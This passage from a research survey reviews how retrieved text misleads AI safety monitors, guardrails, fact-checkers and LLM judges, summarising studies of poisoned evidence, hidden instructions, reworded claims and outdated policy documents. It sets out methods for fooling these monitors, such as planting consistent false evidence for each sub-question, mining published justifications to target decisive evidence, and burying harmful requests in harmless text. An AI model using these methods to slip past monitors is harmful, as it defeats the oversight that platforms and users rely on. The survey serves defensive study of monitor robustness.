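A classifier that retrieves a written policy depends even more on the retrieved text. The hate-speech monitor of Willats and colleagues splits a policy into pieces, retrieves those relevant to a post and passes them to a language model tuned to rely on documents over its built-in knowledge. It classified 98.4% of the 3,728 short test posts in HateCheck correctly. OpenAI's moderation service scored slightly higher, at 99.4%, when the team counted only its hate categories.

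The retrieval monitor handled a policy change better than Llama Guard 3. Willats and colleagues added three groups to the policy's list of protected identities: Trump voters, furries (people who identify with animal characters) and homeless people. They then created test posts by inserting each group's name into HateCheck's templates. The retrieval monitor's F1 score fell slightly, from 0.988 to 0.972. Llama Guard 3's score, counting only its hate category, fell from 0.887 to 0.420 because it had not been trained to protect most of these groups and had no policy text to edit.

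The team then removed each group from the list in turn, which shows fairly directly what a wrong or outdated policy would do. The monitor caught 333 of 354 attacks on Trump voters while they were on the list, but allowed at least 341 of the same posts once the group was removed. The figures for the other two groups were even higher. Allowing the posts was correct in the experiment, because the policy no longer protected the group. But if a disgruntled employee had deleted the entry, or the index still held a version from before the platform added it, the monitor would have allowed the same posts and cited the policy in its explanation. Researchers have since built a benchmark of stale documents to measure errors caused by outdated versions.

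Removing homeless people from the list also lowered the monitor's detection rate for attacks on Trump voters, who were still on the list, from 94% to 85%. Removing furries lowered it to 86%. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions in the policy caused these drops. An operator who tested only the changed clause would have missed them.

With every label reversed, Class-RAG still caught nearly 88% of harmful prompts, while deleting one group from a list made the policy monitor pass almost every attack on that group. Part of the reason must be the design, since Willats and colleagues chose a language model that keeps to its documents. The questions also differ, and a model's built-in knowledge can counter a false document only where training supplied an answer. A safety-trained model has seen a great deal about violence and sexual content, but platforms make different choices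 about whether a hate-speech policy should cover Trump voters.

Several guardrails, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read the policy each time they judge content. Other examples listed in *AdaGuard* (2026) include DynaGuard, Qwen3Guard and SingGuard. *SingGuard* (2026) explains that guardrails trained on fixed labels may not follow a new policy in the prompt, because they have learned to link patterns in the content directly to verdicts. SingGuard's developers therefore trained it on the same content under different policies, changing the correct verdict to match each policy.

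When Lu and colleagues revised the policy for their 50,000 posts, the correct label changed for a fifth of them. CaseLaw, whose stored cases were relabelled, lost less than two points of average precision and recall. A language model that was still given examples with the old labels fell from about 65% to 54% on both measures. Class-RAG fell from about 79% to 66%, even though its library was also editable. One possible reason is that its fine-tuned classifier had learned the old policy during training. If so, the same resistance that protects a classifier from false labels in retrieved examples also makes it slow to adopt corrected ones.

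### Harmless passages in the text under review

She et al. studied guardrails that don't retrieve anything themselves but judge text that comes with retrieved passages attached. In this setup, harmless passages should not change the guardrail's verdict.

The team tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they instructed to act as guardrails. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and paired each with the five Wikipedia passages that a word-matching search ranked highest. Nobody had planted or altered the passages.

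When the guardrails judged the queries, 10.9% of verdicts flipped on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five models. On average, 72% of the flips went from right to wrong, meaning the guardrail now let through a harmful query it had caught before. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, did worst. Its verdict flipped on 24% of the queries, and about nine in ten of those flips went from right to wrong.

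The guardrails also judged chatbots' answers. The researchers collected 54,179 answers from eight models and showed each guardrail the same answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its retrieved passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. These answers had no correct labels, so the researchers labelled 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. That average is rough, because they labelled only 30 flips per guardrail and the share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. A guardrail's consistency on queries was also a poor guide to its consistency on answers. For example, GPT-oss-20B was the second most consistent of the five on queries but the least consistent on answers.

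One retrieved passage was enough to cause most of the flips in verdict, and increasing the number to ten added few more. But for some models, the extra passages made a larger share of the flips go from right to wrong. For Llama Guard 4 judging queries, that share rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

When the team replaced the search results with random Wikipedia passages, the flip rate on queries fell for three guardrails and rose for two. On answers, it fell for four of the five, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Because the random passages carry no information about the request, much of the instability must come from the presence of extra text, whatever its relevance. Switching to embedding-based search generally reduced the flips but did not come close to eliminating them.

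Retrieved passages seem to push guardrails toward "safe" whether or not the query is harmful. She and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,569 harmless queries, taken from benchmarks of requests that guardrails tend to block by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of the flips were for the worse, and false alarms fell overall. The team suggests that guardrails associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or that they default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. Either way, the bias would help someone who hides a harmful request in harmless text, which requires no access to any corpus.

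She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Letting the model reason for longer reduced GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on answers, but GPT-oss-20B ran out of its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guardrail to ignore any retrieved passages reduced the flip rate for three of the five guardrails on queries and all five on answers. But for four of the five, it also raised the share of query flips that went from right to wrong.

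A simpler way to fix the query check is to run the guardrail on the query alone, before the system attaches any retrieved text, as She et al. did in their baseline. This leaves the retrieved passages unscreened, so a system whose corpus might contain planted text would need a separate check for them.

Retrieval can also weaken the safety behaviour of the chatbot that a guardrail backs up. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on more than 5,000 harmful questions. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of them without retrieval and 9.2% with it, and for about 82% of the unsafe answers given with retrieval, the retrieved documents contained nothing harmful. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and found that compliance with harmful requests rose from 28.7% to 47.1%.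 Even pages that warned against the requested behaviour made answers more harmful on average, though this effect was much smaller for most of the six closed models they tested. Pages on unrelated topics had no such effect, whereas random passages changed the verdicts of She and colleagues' guardrails nearly as much as relevant ones did. The two problems may therefore have different causes, and a fix for the chatbot might not fix its guardrail.

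Nawal and colleagues also tried Llama Guard 3 as a defence, showing it the request and the web page together. It blocked 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it blocked only 35.0%. Some of that drop is reasonable, since many of the pages were warnings or neutral accounts that are fine to summarise. But when Llama Guard 3 judged pages on their own, it flagged only 39.4% of those that directly helped with the harmful act. Its verdicts depended mainly on the request, so a harmful page paired with an innocent question has a good chance of getting past it.

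## How planted evidence changes the verdicts of fact-checkers and critics

Developers can instruct a guardrail to ignore retrieved passages, but a fact-checker needs them to reach its verdict. It has to process the planted page along with the genuine ones and determine which are reliable.

Fact-checkers have some protection that the question-answering systems in the PoisonedRAG tests lacked. Their corpora usually hold something about the claim, such as news reports, medical papers or earlier fact-checks, so genuine evidence tends to stay in the top-k results alongside the planted text. Many fact-checkers must also justify their verdicts, and a person who reads the justification may notice a problem. When its sources conflict, a fact-checker can answer "not enough information" instead of giving the verdict the attacker wanted. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026)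 adds that planted evidence must read coherently as well as rank highly.

In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on a simple fact-checker built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In their heaviest main test, 88% of the retrieved evidence was planted, but the attack reversed the fact-checker's verdict on only 57% of claims. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was 97%. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and questions differ, but the fact-checker result shows that planting most of the evidence does not always reverse the verdict.

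### Early attacks on fact-checkers

Researchers first measured the problem on small neural networks trained only for fact-checking, before chatbots were in wide use. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) attacked three such systems using claims from FEVER, a set of about 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles. For each claim, they used a language model called Grover to generate ten fake articles with the claim as their title, then added these to the Wikipedia text.

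The tests covered claims that were false or could not be settled using Wikipedia. Planted evidence reduced accuracy from 73% to 29% for one system, from 71% to 29% for another and from 76% to 52% for the third. When only one planted sentence per claim reached the systems, accuracy was still 35%, 34% and 61%, respectively.

Accuracy kept falling as more sentences were planted, and it fell most where no genuine evidence competed with them. The accuracy of KGAT, one of the systems, fell from 73% to 42% on false claims, which Wikipedia contradicted, and from 69% to 16% on claims that Wikipedia could not settle. Planted pages also rank most easily on subjects with little coverage.

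Du and colleagues also gave two of the systems ordinary news articles on the same topics, from a collection of 74 million, and accuracy dropped by only about three points. This suggests that text written for one particular claim is much more dangerous than ordinary web text, but it is weak evidence about heated topics, because few people lie about the subjects in FEVER. The result for Grover may be somewhat inflated, because Grover copied the claim word for word in about a fifth of cases.

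People were poor at spotting the planted evidence. The team showed crowd workers five pieces of evidence for each of 1,000 claims and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers found 23.6% of the planted pieces, and just over half of the pieces they flagged were genuine. Grover's writing was not very polished. One of its passages about diabetes in India, from another part of the study, contained the figure "-9 145 trillion". Current models write far better, so a moderator who skims the evidence behind a verdict is unlikely to do better than those workers.

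An attacker can also target genuine evidence. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) distinguishes planting false evidence from camouflaging true evidence, which means editing a genuine document so that the retriever misses it or the crucial detail disappears. Camouflage mostly changed verdicts to "not enough information". Paraphrasing the evidence to leave out the relevant detail, without adding anything false, cut KGAT's accuracy on true claims from 89% to 51%. But the attack worked only when the attacker could replace the original document, which is possible on a wiki but much harder on a newspaper's website. According to *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), researchers have since developed attacks that add "jamming" documents to make correct evidence harder to find or use, so an attacker may no longer need to edit existing documents.

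Planting evidence needed no such access. With the true evidence still in the corpus, Abdelnabi and Fritz cut KGAT's accuracy on false claims from 71.2% to 38.4% by planting evidence. Adding a single sentence lowered it to 44%. Deleting the true evidence as well made little further difference. This was perhaps the most worrying result, because it meant that the system gave the true evidence very little weight once other evidence agreed with the claim. Planted evidence could make these early systems accept false claims but rarely made them reject true ones.

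### One false passage among ten

Large language models contain much more knowledge than KGAT did and can compare sources, so one might expect them to cope better. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven of them, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now old. The test used 50 true and 50 false claims from each of four datasets, which covered general knowledge, science, climate and health.

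The attacker in this study knows the claim and can add passages of up to 50 words to the corpus. It cannot see the fact-checker, the retriever or the existing documents, and it cannot remove anything. Before planting its passages, it refines them by testing them on its own fact-checker with genuine evidence from the open web, so they can still be persuasive when true evidence is present. The passages contain false statements but no hidden instructions.

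With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded in 86% of cases on average when the models read five passages, and in 75% when they read ten. The second result is more informative because at least half of the passages the models read were genuine.

The results for GPT-4o on the 100 FEVER claims, with ten passages read, show how little it took:

| Planted passages per claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
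|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with the verdict reversed | 44 | 53 | 59 | 57 | 63 |

A single false passage beside nine genuine ones reversed 44 verdicts, and four more passages added only 19. If each passage had an independent 44% chance of fooling the model, five of them would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.44)^5 ≈ 0.94

which would mean about 94 claims. The actual figure of 63 suggests that the claims differ a good deal among themselves. Some give way to the first passage and others resist all five. The dip at four passages is small enough to be chance, although Wu and colleagues did find cases in which extra passages pushed a model from the attacker's verdict to "not enough information".

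GPT-4o had judged all of these claims correctly when it read five clean passages, so all 44 reversals can be attributed to the planted text. The cause is less certain for the other ten models, which were not screened this way. Some of them may have misjudged some claims even without the planted text, and the attack success rate would count those errors as successes.

The screening also excluded the hardest claims. In a separate test on FEVER, with five of the ten passages planted, the attack succeeded on 52% of claims that GPT-4o judged correctly both with and without retrieval. It succeeded on 75% of claims where retrieval had switched the verdict between supported and refuted, and on 98% where GPT-4o had answered "not enough information" both times. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in much weaker systems, and it is a problem for monitors that search only when they are unsure.

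When the models read ten passages, nearly every planted passage reached them, whether it came from ADMIT, PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG. Yet with five planted passages, ADMIT's success rate averaged 13.8 points higher than PoisonedRAG's. The difference must lie mostly in how well the passages hold up when genuine sources contradict them. For the claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, flat denials failed in rehearsal. The passage that worked described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital and The Hague as the capital in practice, so a model could accept everything in the genuine sources and still reach the wrong verdict.

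Crude lies are less likely to mislead a model. One planted passage cited a leaked ministry report to argue that the sea around Tuvalu is not rising. Llama 3.3 accepted this claim, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but followed the genuine evidence.

Requiring the model to justify its verdict provided little protection. In every successful attack in the main comparison, the justification also stated the false verdict. A few justifications were hedged, and in one case o1-mini returned "refuted" but gave a justification that rejected the planted passage, a mismatch that a careful reader would catch. Most readers of a fact-check, however, would see a verdict and an explanation that agree.

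All these figures count a verdict of "not enough information" as a failure for the attacker. This correctly measures whether an attacker can choose the verdict, but it understates the harm to the monitor. He et al. reported both measures. In one of their tests, the attack reversed 46% of verdicts and made 65% wrong in some way, including those where the system could no longer settle the claim.

### Splitting a claim into questions

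More elaborate fact-checkers break a claim into smaller questions and search for each one. He and colleagues attacked two of these systems, InFact and DEFAME. InFact, which won a 2024 competition in automated fact-checking, writes a list of sub-questions and answers them in turn. DEFAME chooses further searches based on what it has already found. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, each with its own small corpus averaging 823 web documents. The team kept only claims that each system had judged correctly before the attack.

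Splitting a claim into separate questions can defeat an attacker who did not plan for it. One of the claims was that Sean Connery had refused in a letter to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG produces documents that repeat the claim, such as a report that friends of Connery confirm the letter. A system that asks who first published the story runs a different search, which does not retrieve the planted documents. It finds that the story came from Scoopertino, a satirical site about Apple.

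When the number of planted documents was 8% of the number of genuine ones, or about 66 per claim, the PoisonedRAG attack reversed 57.4% of the simple fact-checker's verdicts, 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's.

He and colleagues designed Fact2Fiction to attack fact-checkers that split a claim into sub-questions. It guesses the sub-questions and plants evidence for each, keeping the answers consistent so that they support one false story. At 1%, or about eight planted documents per claim, it reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's, compared with 43.4% for the simple fact-checker, which does no splitting. Splitting therefore gave essentially no protection at that level against an attacker who expects it. At 8% it helped a little. The attack reversed 63.6% of DEFAME's verdicts and 59.9% of InFact's, compared with 65.7% for the simple fact-checker.

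InFact's result is more striking because only a quarter of the evidence it retrieved at 1% was planted. Cross-checking should have caught the lie, but it depends on the sub-questions failing independently, and an attacker who writes a consistent story makes them fail together.

Repeated searching did not protect the fact-checkers in the ADMIT study either. Wu and colleagues tested an agent that wrote its own queries and kept searching until it was ready to give a verdict. With five planted passages per claim, it returned the attacker's verdict in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. On three of the four datasets, it did worse than the fact-checker that searched only once. The extra queries were all about the same claim, so they kept retrieving the same passages.

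### Justifications as a security risk

Fact2Fiction also exploits the justifications that fact-checkers deliberately publish. The attacker submits the claim and reads the justification to learn which evidence decided the verdict. It can then plant documents that directly counter that evidence, putting most of them where they will most affect the verdict.

Suppose the critic in the kidney-drug example explains that it rejected 40 mg because the medical society withdrew the older guideline. Someone who wants 40 mg approved now knows to plant a fake notice that the society has reinstated the guideline, since general praise for the drug would be wasted effort.

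He and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and report that justifications raised the attack's success rate by up to 12.4 points. That maximum comes from InFact at 1%, where spreading the planted documents evenly over the sub-questions, instead of concentrating them on the important ones, lowered success from 46.0% to 33.6%, a difference of about 34 verdicts on 274 claims. At 2% the same change lowered success by only 1.9 points, presumably because an attacker with more documents can cover every sub-question. DEFAME showed a steadier drop, of 7.8 points at 1% and 4.0 at 8%.

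Using the justification to decide what the planted documents should say helped the attack less when there were few of them. Without this step, success at a 1% poisoning rate fell by 1.5 points on DEFAME, or about four claims, and by 2.6 points on InFact. At 8%, it fell by 3.7 and 6.6 points. The team removed the two uses of the justification only one at a time, so the total benefit of reading it is unknown.

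Keeping justifications secret would probably not help much anyway, because the ADMIT attack reversed most verdicts without access to them. The attacker develops the attack on a substitute system, and it carries over because similar things persuade different models. The code for DEFAME and InFact is also public, so an attacker could run a copy and read the justifications there, even if the operator hid them.

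Withholding justifications would therefore give an operator some protection against an attacker with a small budget and no good substitute for them. The drawbacks would be serious, since moderators could no longer see which document led to a verdict, and people whose posts were wrongly marked false would have no stated reason to contest. Showing justifications only to moderators and people who appeal would reduce these drawbacks, but an attacker could also file an appeal to obtain one.

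### Tests on newer models

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether this has made fact-checkers safer. It tests two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. The fact-checker reads three documents about each claim and chooses among six verdicts, from true to false with degrees between, plus "uncertain". The researchers then replace one, two or all three documents with planted ones.

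The reported figures measure accuracy, not attack success. Even with clean evidence, no method got more than 54% of the verdicts exactly right, because "mostly true" is hard to tell from "half true".

The most damaging attack on average took genuine documents and changed the details that mattered, such as a date, a dose or a name. GPT-5.4's accuracy under this attack depended heavily on how the fact-checker used it:

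| How GPT-5.4 reached its verdict | No planted documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything and judged once | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Built arguments for and against | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Split the claim into single facts | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Assessed the evidence in stages | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Two of the methods did no better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time, even though two of the three documents they saw were genuine.

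The simplest method held up best here, which is surprising given the effort put into the others. The scoring may partly explain the second row. When Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, the method that argued both sides scored 61 out of 100 with one altered document, down from 83. Its verdicts probably moved toward the middle of the scale more often than they reversed, since a system that argues a forged document's case will tend to find some merit on both sides.

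Splitting the claim worked poorly in the GPE test, but it gave InFact and DEFAME some protection, at least against PoisonedRAG. A likely reason is that those two systems ran a new search for each sub-question, which gave them a chance of finding clean documents. The fact-checker in the GPE test had the same three documents for every part of the claim. If so, the protection comes from the extra searches rather than the splitting itself.

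GPE also tested documents with hidden instructions. When two of the three documents contained instructions to return a particular verdict, GPT-5.4 got only 7.5% of claims right if it judged in a single step. Assessing the evidence in stages kept accuracy at 53.3%, almost the same as with clean evidence, because the final step does not receive the raw documents. The same design's accuracy fell to 17.1% when the documents contained altered facts, so a defence that works against hidden instructions can be nearly useless against false evidence. Instructions had less effect in the older ADMIT study, where an instruction-based attack never reversed more than 8% of GPT-4o's verdicts on FEVER. The two studies used different instructions and different shares of planted documents, so this does not mean that newer models are easier to manipulate with instructions.

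Because the researchers gave the planted documents directly to the fact-checker, these figures don't measure how often such documents would be retrieved. But a 2026 model given one false document and two true ones was still wrong much more often than with clean evidence. More capable models may do better, but nobody appears to have repeated the ADMIT or Fact2Fiction attacks on them.

### Rewording the claim

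Someone who cannot plant evidence may still control the wording of the claim. This is normal on a social network, where the person who writes a false post also writes the text that the fact-checker will search for.

In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,642 claims to make them harder to check while keeping their meaning, and left the evidence unchanged. Some rewrites made the system search for the wrong things, and others made the claim harder to compare with the evidence it found. DEFAME's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%. Accuracy also fell for two other systems that search the web, from 77.5% to 61.9% for HiSS and from 66.1% to 51.1% for LEMMA. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the claims were split almost evenly between true and false.

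Whether a reworded claim still means the same thing is partly a matter of judgement. The team relaxed its automatic checks for the final count and had people review the doubtful cases, so a few of the changed verdicts may reflect a change in the claim's meaning. Older tricks that garbled the spelling lowered DEFAME's score by only six to eight points.

This attack changes x in the retrieval formula, while planting changes D. Checking the quality of the corpus would not detect this attack, because every document the system reads is genuine. An attacker could also combine the two methods by writing both the claim and the planted page so that their words match.

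Research on defences lags behind research on these attacks. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, counted 53 attacks and found defences designed for only 13 of them. Thirteen of the 53 attacks targeted evidence, and only two of those had a defence. One of these two attacks adds irrelevant search results and the other removes details from genuine evidence, so by this count nobody had built a defence specifically for fact-checkers against planted falsehoods.

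### Critics that search the web

The same attacks ought to work on a critic that looks up an answer's claims before grading it, but researchers do not appear to have published a test of an LLM judge whose web search results include planted evidence.

Most research on attacking judges targets weak points other than the evidence they retrieve. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attacks such as fake reasoning succeeded consistently across tasks and models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) catalogues attacks on judges, including one that poisons a judge's training data. Poisoning 1% of that data raised the judge's scores for the attacker's model from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5. Neither result shows how a judge would respond to a false web page.

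The closest evidence comes from agents that search the web to answer questions. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) built a small artificial internet and put one plausible false article at the top of the search results. Accuracy collapsed in all six leading models tested, even though true articles were freely available. The models barely searched any further and remained overconfident. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 research tasks with a misleading document present. The model answered 12 of 100 correctly, and 28 when given a general instruction to verify what it retrieved. It had usually found some truthful evidence too, so a lack of such evidence does not fully explain the failures.

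A critic might do better than these agents, because it starts with a specific statement to test and doesn't have to produce its own answer. But some critics are judges that must choose the better of two answers, and unlike fact-checkers, they often can't say that the evidence is insufficient. In the ADMIT tests, many failed attacks led to a verdict of "not enough information" instead of the one the attacker wanted. A judge without that option has to pick one of the answers, so a planted page that only raises doubts about the correct one could make it pick the other. If developers use the judge's choices as preference data to train other models, the error may also persist after the page is gone.

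## How outdated documents lead monitors to wrong verdicts

The withdrawn guideline in the kidney-drug example misled the critic just as the seller's page did. Nobody had planted the guideline, so a filter that looks for planted text would not flag it.

### Why old versions rank as high as new ones

When an organisation amends a rule, it usually keeps most of the text and changes a clause or a number. In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions, so the retriever ranks them close together. *TEMPS* (2026) adds that embedding retrievers are built on encoders not trained to make temporal distinctions.

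*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much versions of the same rule overlap in a collection of amended laws, university regulations, company policies and terms of service that a language model wrote for the study. Their average similarity was between 0.61 and 0.73, depending on the field. The candidate documents in five earlier collections of time-sensitive questions had similarities of 0.34 to 0.58.

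Old versions also pile up. Suppose a corpus holds the current version of a rule and m old ones, with scores so close that their order is effectively random. Then, for k no larger than m + 1,

P(current version ranks first) = 1 / (m + 1)

P(current version is in the top k) = k / (m + 1)

If a document has six old versions, all seven versions score equally, and ties are broken at random, the current version ranks first one time in seven and misses the top five two times in seven. Real scores are never exactly tied, but an operator who keeps every version makes the problem worse with each amendment, because each one adds another old version that can outrank the current one.

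Sometimes the older version of a document is the right one to retrieve. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked an ordinary retriever for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The setting was not added until version 2.1. The retriever ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because later pages discuss the setting and the 2.0 page does not. A moderation system can face the same problem when a user appeals a decision about a post from last year, if the platform judges posts by the rules in force when they were published.

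*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, calls this failure "diachronic blindness", meaning that the system cannot reconstruct what a rule was on a given date or tell apart versions whose differences matter. The paper also distinguishes the date an official system recorded a rule from the dates the rule is in force. A law published in March may take effect in July, so a monitor that always picked the newest text would apply it four months early.

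### What one outdated passage costs

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark for this problem, built by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia. When a fact had changed between copies, a language model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine that holds both current and past versions of the articles. With ordinary word-matching search, the top five results included an outdated document for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%.

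The team then tested how models answer when given both current and outdated passages. In the first run, each model received one passage with the current answer and two on-topic passages without it. In the second, the team added one outdated passage. The team gave the models today's date and the date each document was last modified, and instructed them to prefer the most recent information.

| Model | Correct without outdated passage | Correct with it | Wrong without outdated passage | Wrong with it |
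|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model did not commit to an answer. Irrelevant passages did far less harm than outdated ones, which are harder to ignore because they answer the question. Increasing the number of irrelevant passages from two to six lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

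Changing the order of the passages had large effects, but the better order depended on the model. Putting the newest first raised Llama-3.1-70B to 88.0% correct, while putting the oldest first lowered it to 74.4%. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the oldest first (61.7%) than with the newest first (40.8%). An operator would therefore have to test the order again after switching models.

These models are now old, and the outdated documents were all earlier versions of the same article. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated material on the open web is more varied. Their results still show that retrieving the current document is not enough if the old one is retrieved with it.

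### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A model that retrieves an outdated rule may have learned the current one in training. Researchers call a clash between built-in knowledge and retrieved text a knowledge conflict. The right response depends on which of the two is out of date. Developers add retrieval so that new documents can correct a model's old knowledge, but a model that accepts these corrections can also let an old document override correct knowledge.

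Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source changed its answer: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In one legal reversal, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. The medical cases include the advice to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, which was once standard and has since been withdrawn or narrowed.

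Models' built-in knowledge was weakest on recent changes in medical advice. Twelve models answered 88% to 100% of questions correctly when the advice had changed years before their training, but only 61% to 90% when it had changed close to their training or later. The two groups contained different questions, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty. Still, telling a monitor to trust its memory would be an unwise way to deal with outdated documents.

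To isolate the harm done by retrieval, the team counted an error only when the model had been right without it:

poisoning rate = (questions right without retrieval but not right with the outdated document) / (questions right without retrieval)

This measure resembles the rate of negative flips in the guardrail tests, except that it leaves out questions the model already got wrong. In each test, the model saw one short line of text giving a year and the old recommendation.

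The outdated line overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's without any instruction to trust the text. The rates rose to 66% and 75% with an instruction in the prompt to follow the document wherever it conflicted with the models' training knowledge. That instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model, out of 53 for Llama and 51 for Qwen, and corrected none.

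The larger test covered all four fields. Its prompt included the instruction and also labelled the old text as the most current documentation.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

In a separate medical experiment, the false label made no detectable difference when the instruction was present, which is some evidence that the label doesn't make this test unfair. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 37% to 61%. Larger models were not consistently safer, and in medicine they did worse than the small ones.

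With the same instruction, a current medical document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that a model had got wrong without it, and it turned no correct answer wrong. This result rules out the explanation that any added text confuses the model. It also shows why builders write such instructions.

GPT-5.5, released in 2026, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without retrieval, depending on the field. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had gotten right. It also lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, but these samples are too small to give reliable rates. Ahmed and colleagues report only one set of figures for this model, so it is unclear how many correct answers it would lose with neutral wording.

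### The same text on two dates

An outdated document differs from a current one in content as well as age, so the comparison above cannot show whether models take time into account. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date. They asked each question twice with the same old text, once as of a date when the text still applied and once as of a date after it had been superseded. The model chose between the old and the new answer.

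In the kidney-drug example, the text would be the 40 mg guideline. If the society withdrew it in 2024, then 40 mg is the right answer for 2022 and the wrong one for 2026. The measure is

gap = (share of old answers while the text applied) − (share of old answers after it stopped applying)

A model that switches every time scores 1, while one that always follows the document or always ignores it scores 0.

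The team tried three versions. The first gave the model only the dates of the document and the question. The other two also told it when the text stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
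| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched on 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, and on nearly all of them when given an explicit end date. The small models still failed on most cases with the end date.

The scores for dates alone are low partly because information is missing. Many old guidelines still apply, so a reader who knows only that a guideline dates from 2015 cannot tell whether it applies in 2026. The model would have to remember the withdrawal. An explicit end date reduces the task to comparing two dates, and experiments on the large models' internals support that interpretation. When the researchers copied the internal state at the question's date from one run to the other, the preference for the old or new answer moved with it. The parts of the network most involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of numbers. These experiments used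 at most 20 cases per model, chosen because the model already switched correctly on them.

### What this implies for monitors

Ahmed and colleagues tested question answering, as did Ouyang and colleagues. Researchers do not appear to have measured how often outdated documents reverse a safety monitor's verdicts.

The results still suggest a risk in a common design. Fact-checkers often have instructions to judge only by their evidence, and the hate-speech monitor of Willats and colleagues uses a model tuned to put documents ahead of built-in knowledge. If the evidence is outdated, such a monitor ignores the built-in knowledge that might have contradicted it. It then rejects statements that are true now and accepts statements that used to be true. A chatbot with old training data is likely to produce the latter.

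A monitor may do better than these tests suggest, because it usually reads several documents and may find the current rule among them. In the HoH tests, where the current passage was always present, one outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points. But a small policy library may return only the old clause, putting the monitor in much the same position as Ahmed and colleagues' models. On platform policy, an outdated line overturned 15% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 41% of Qwen2.5-7B's, even when it was worded neutrally.

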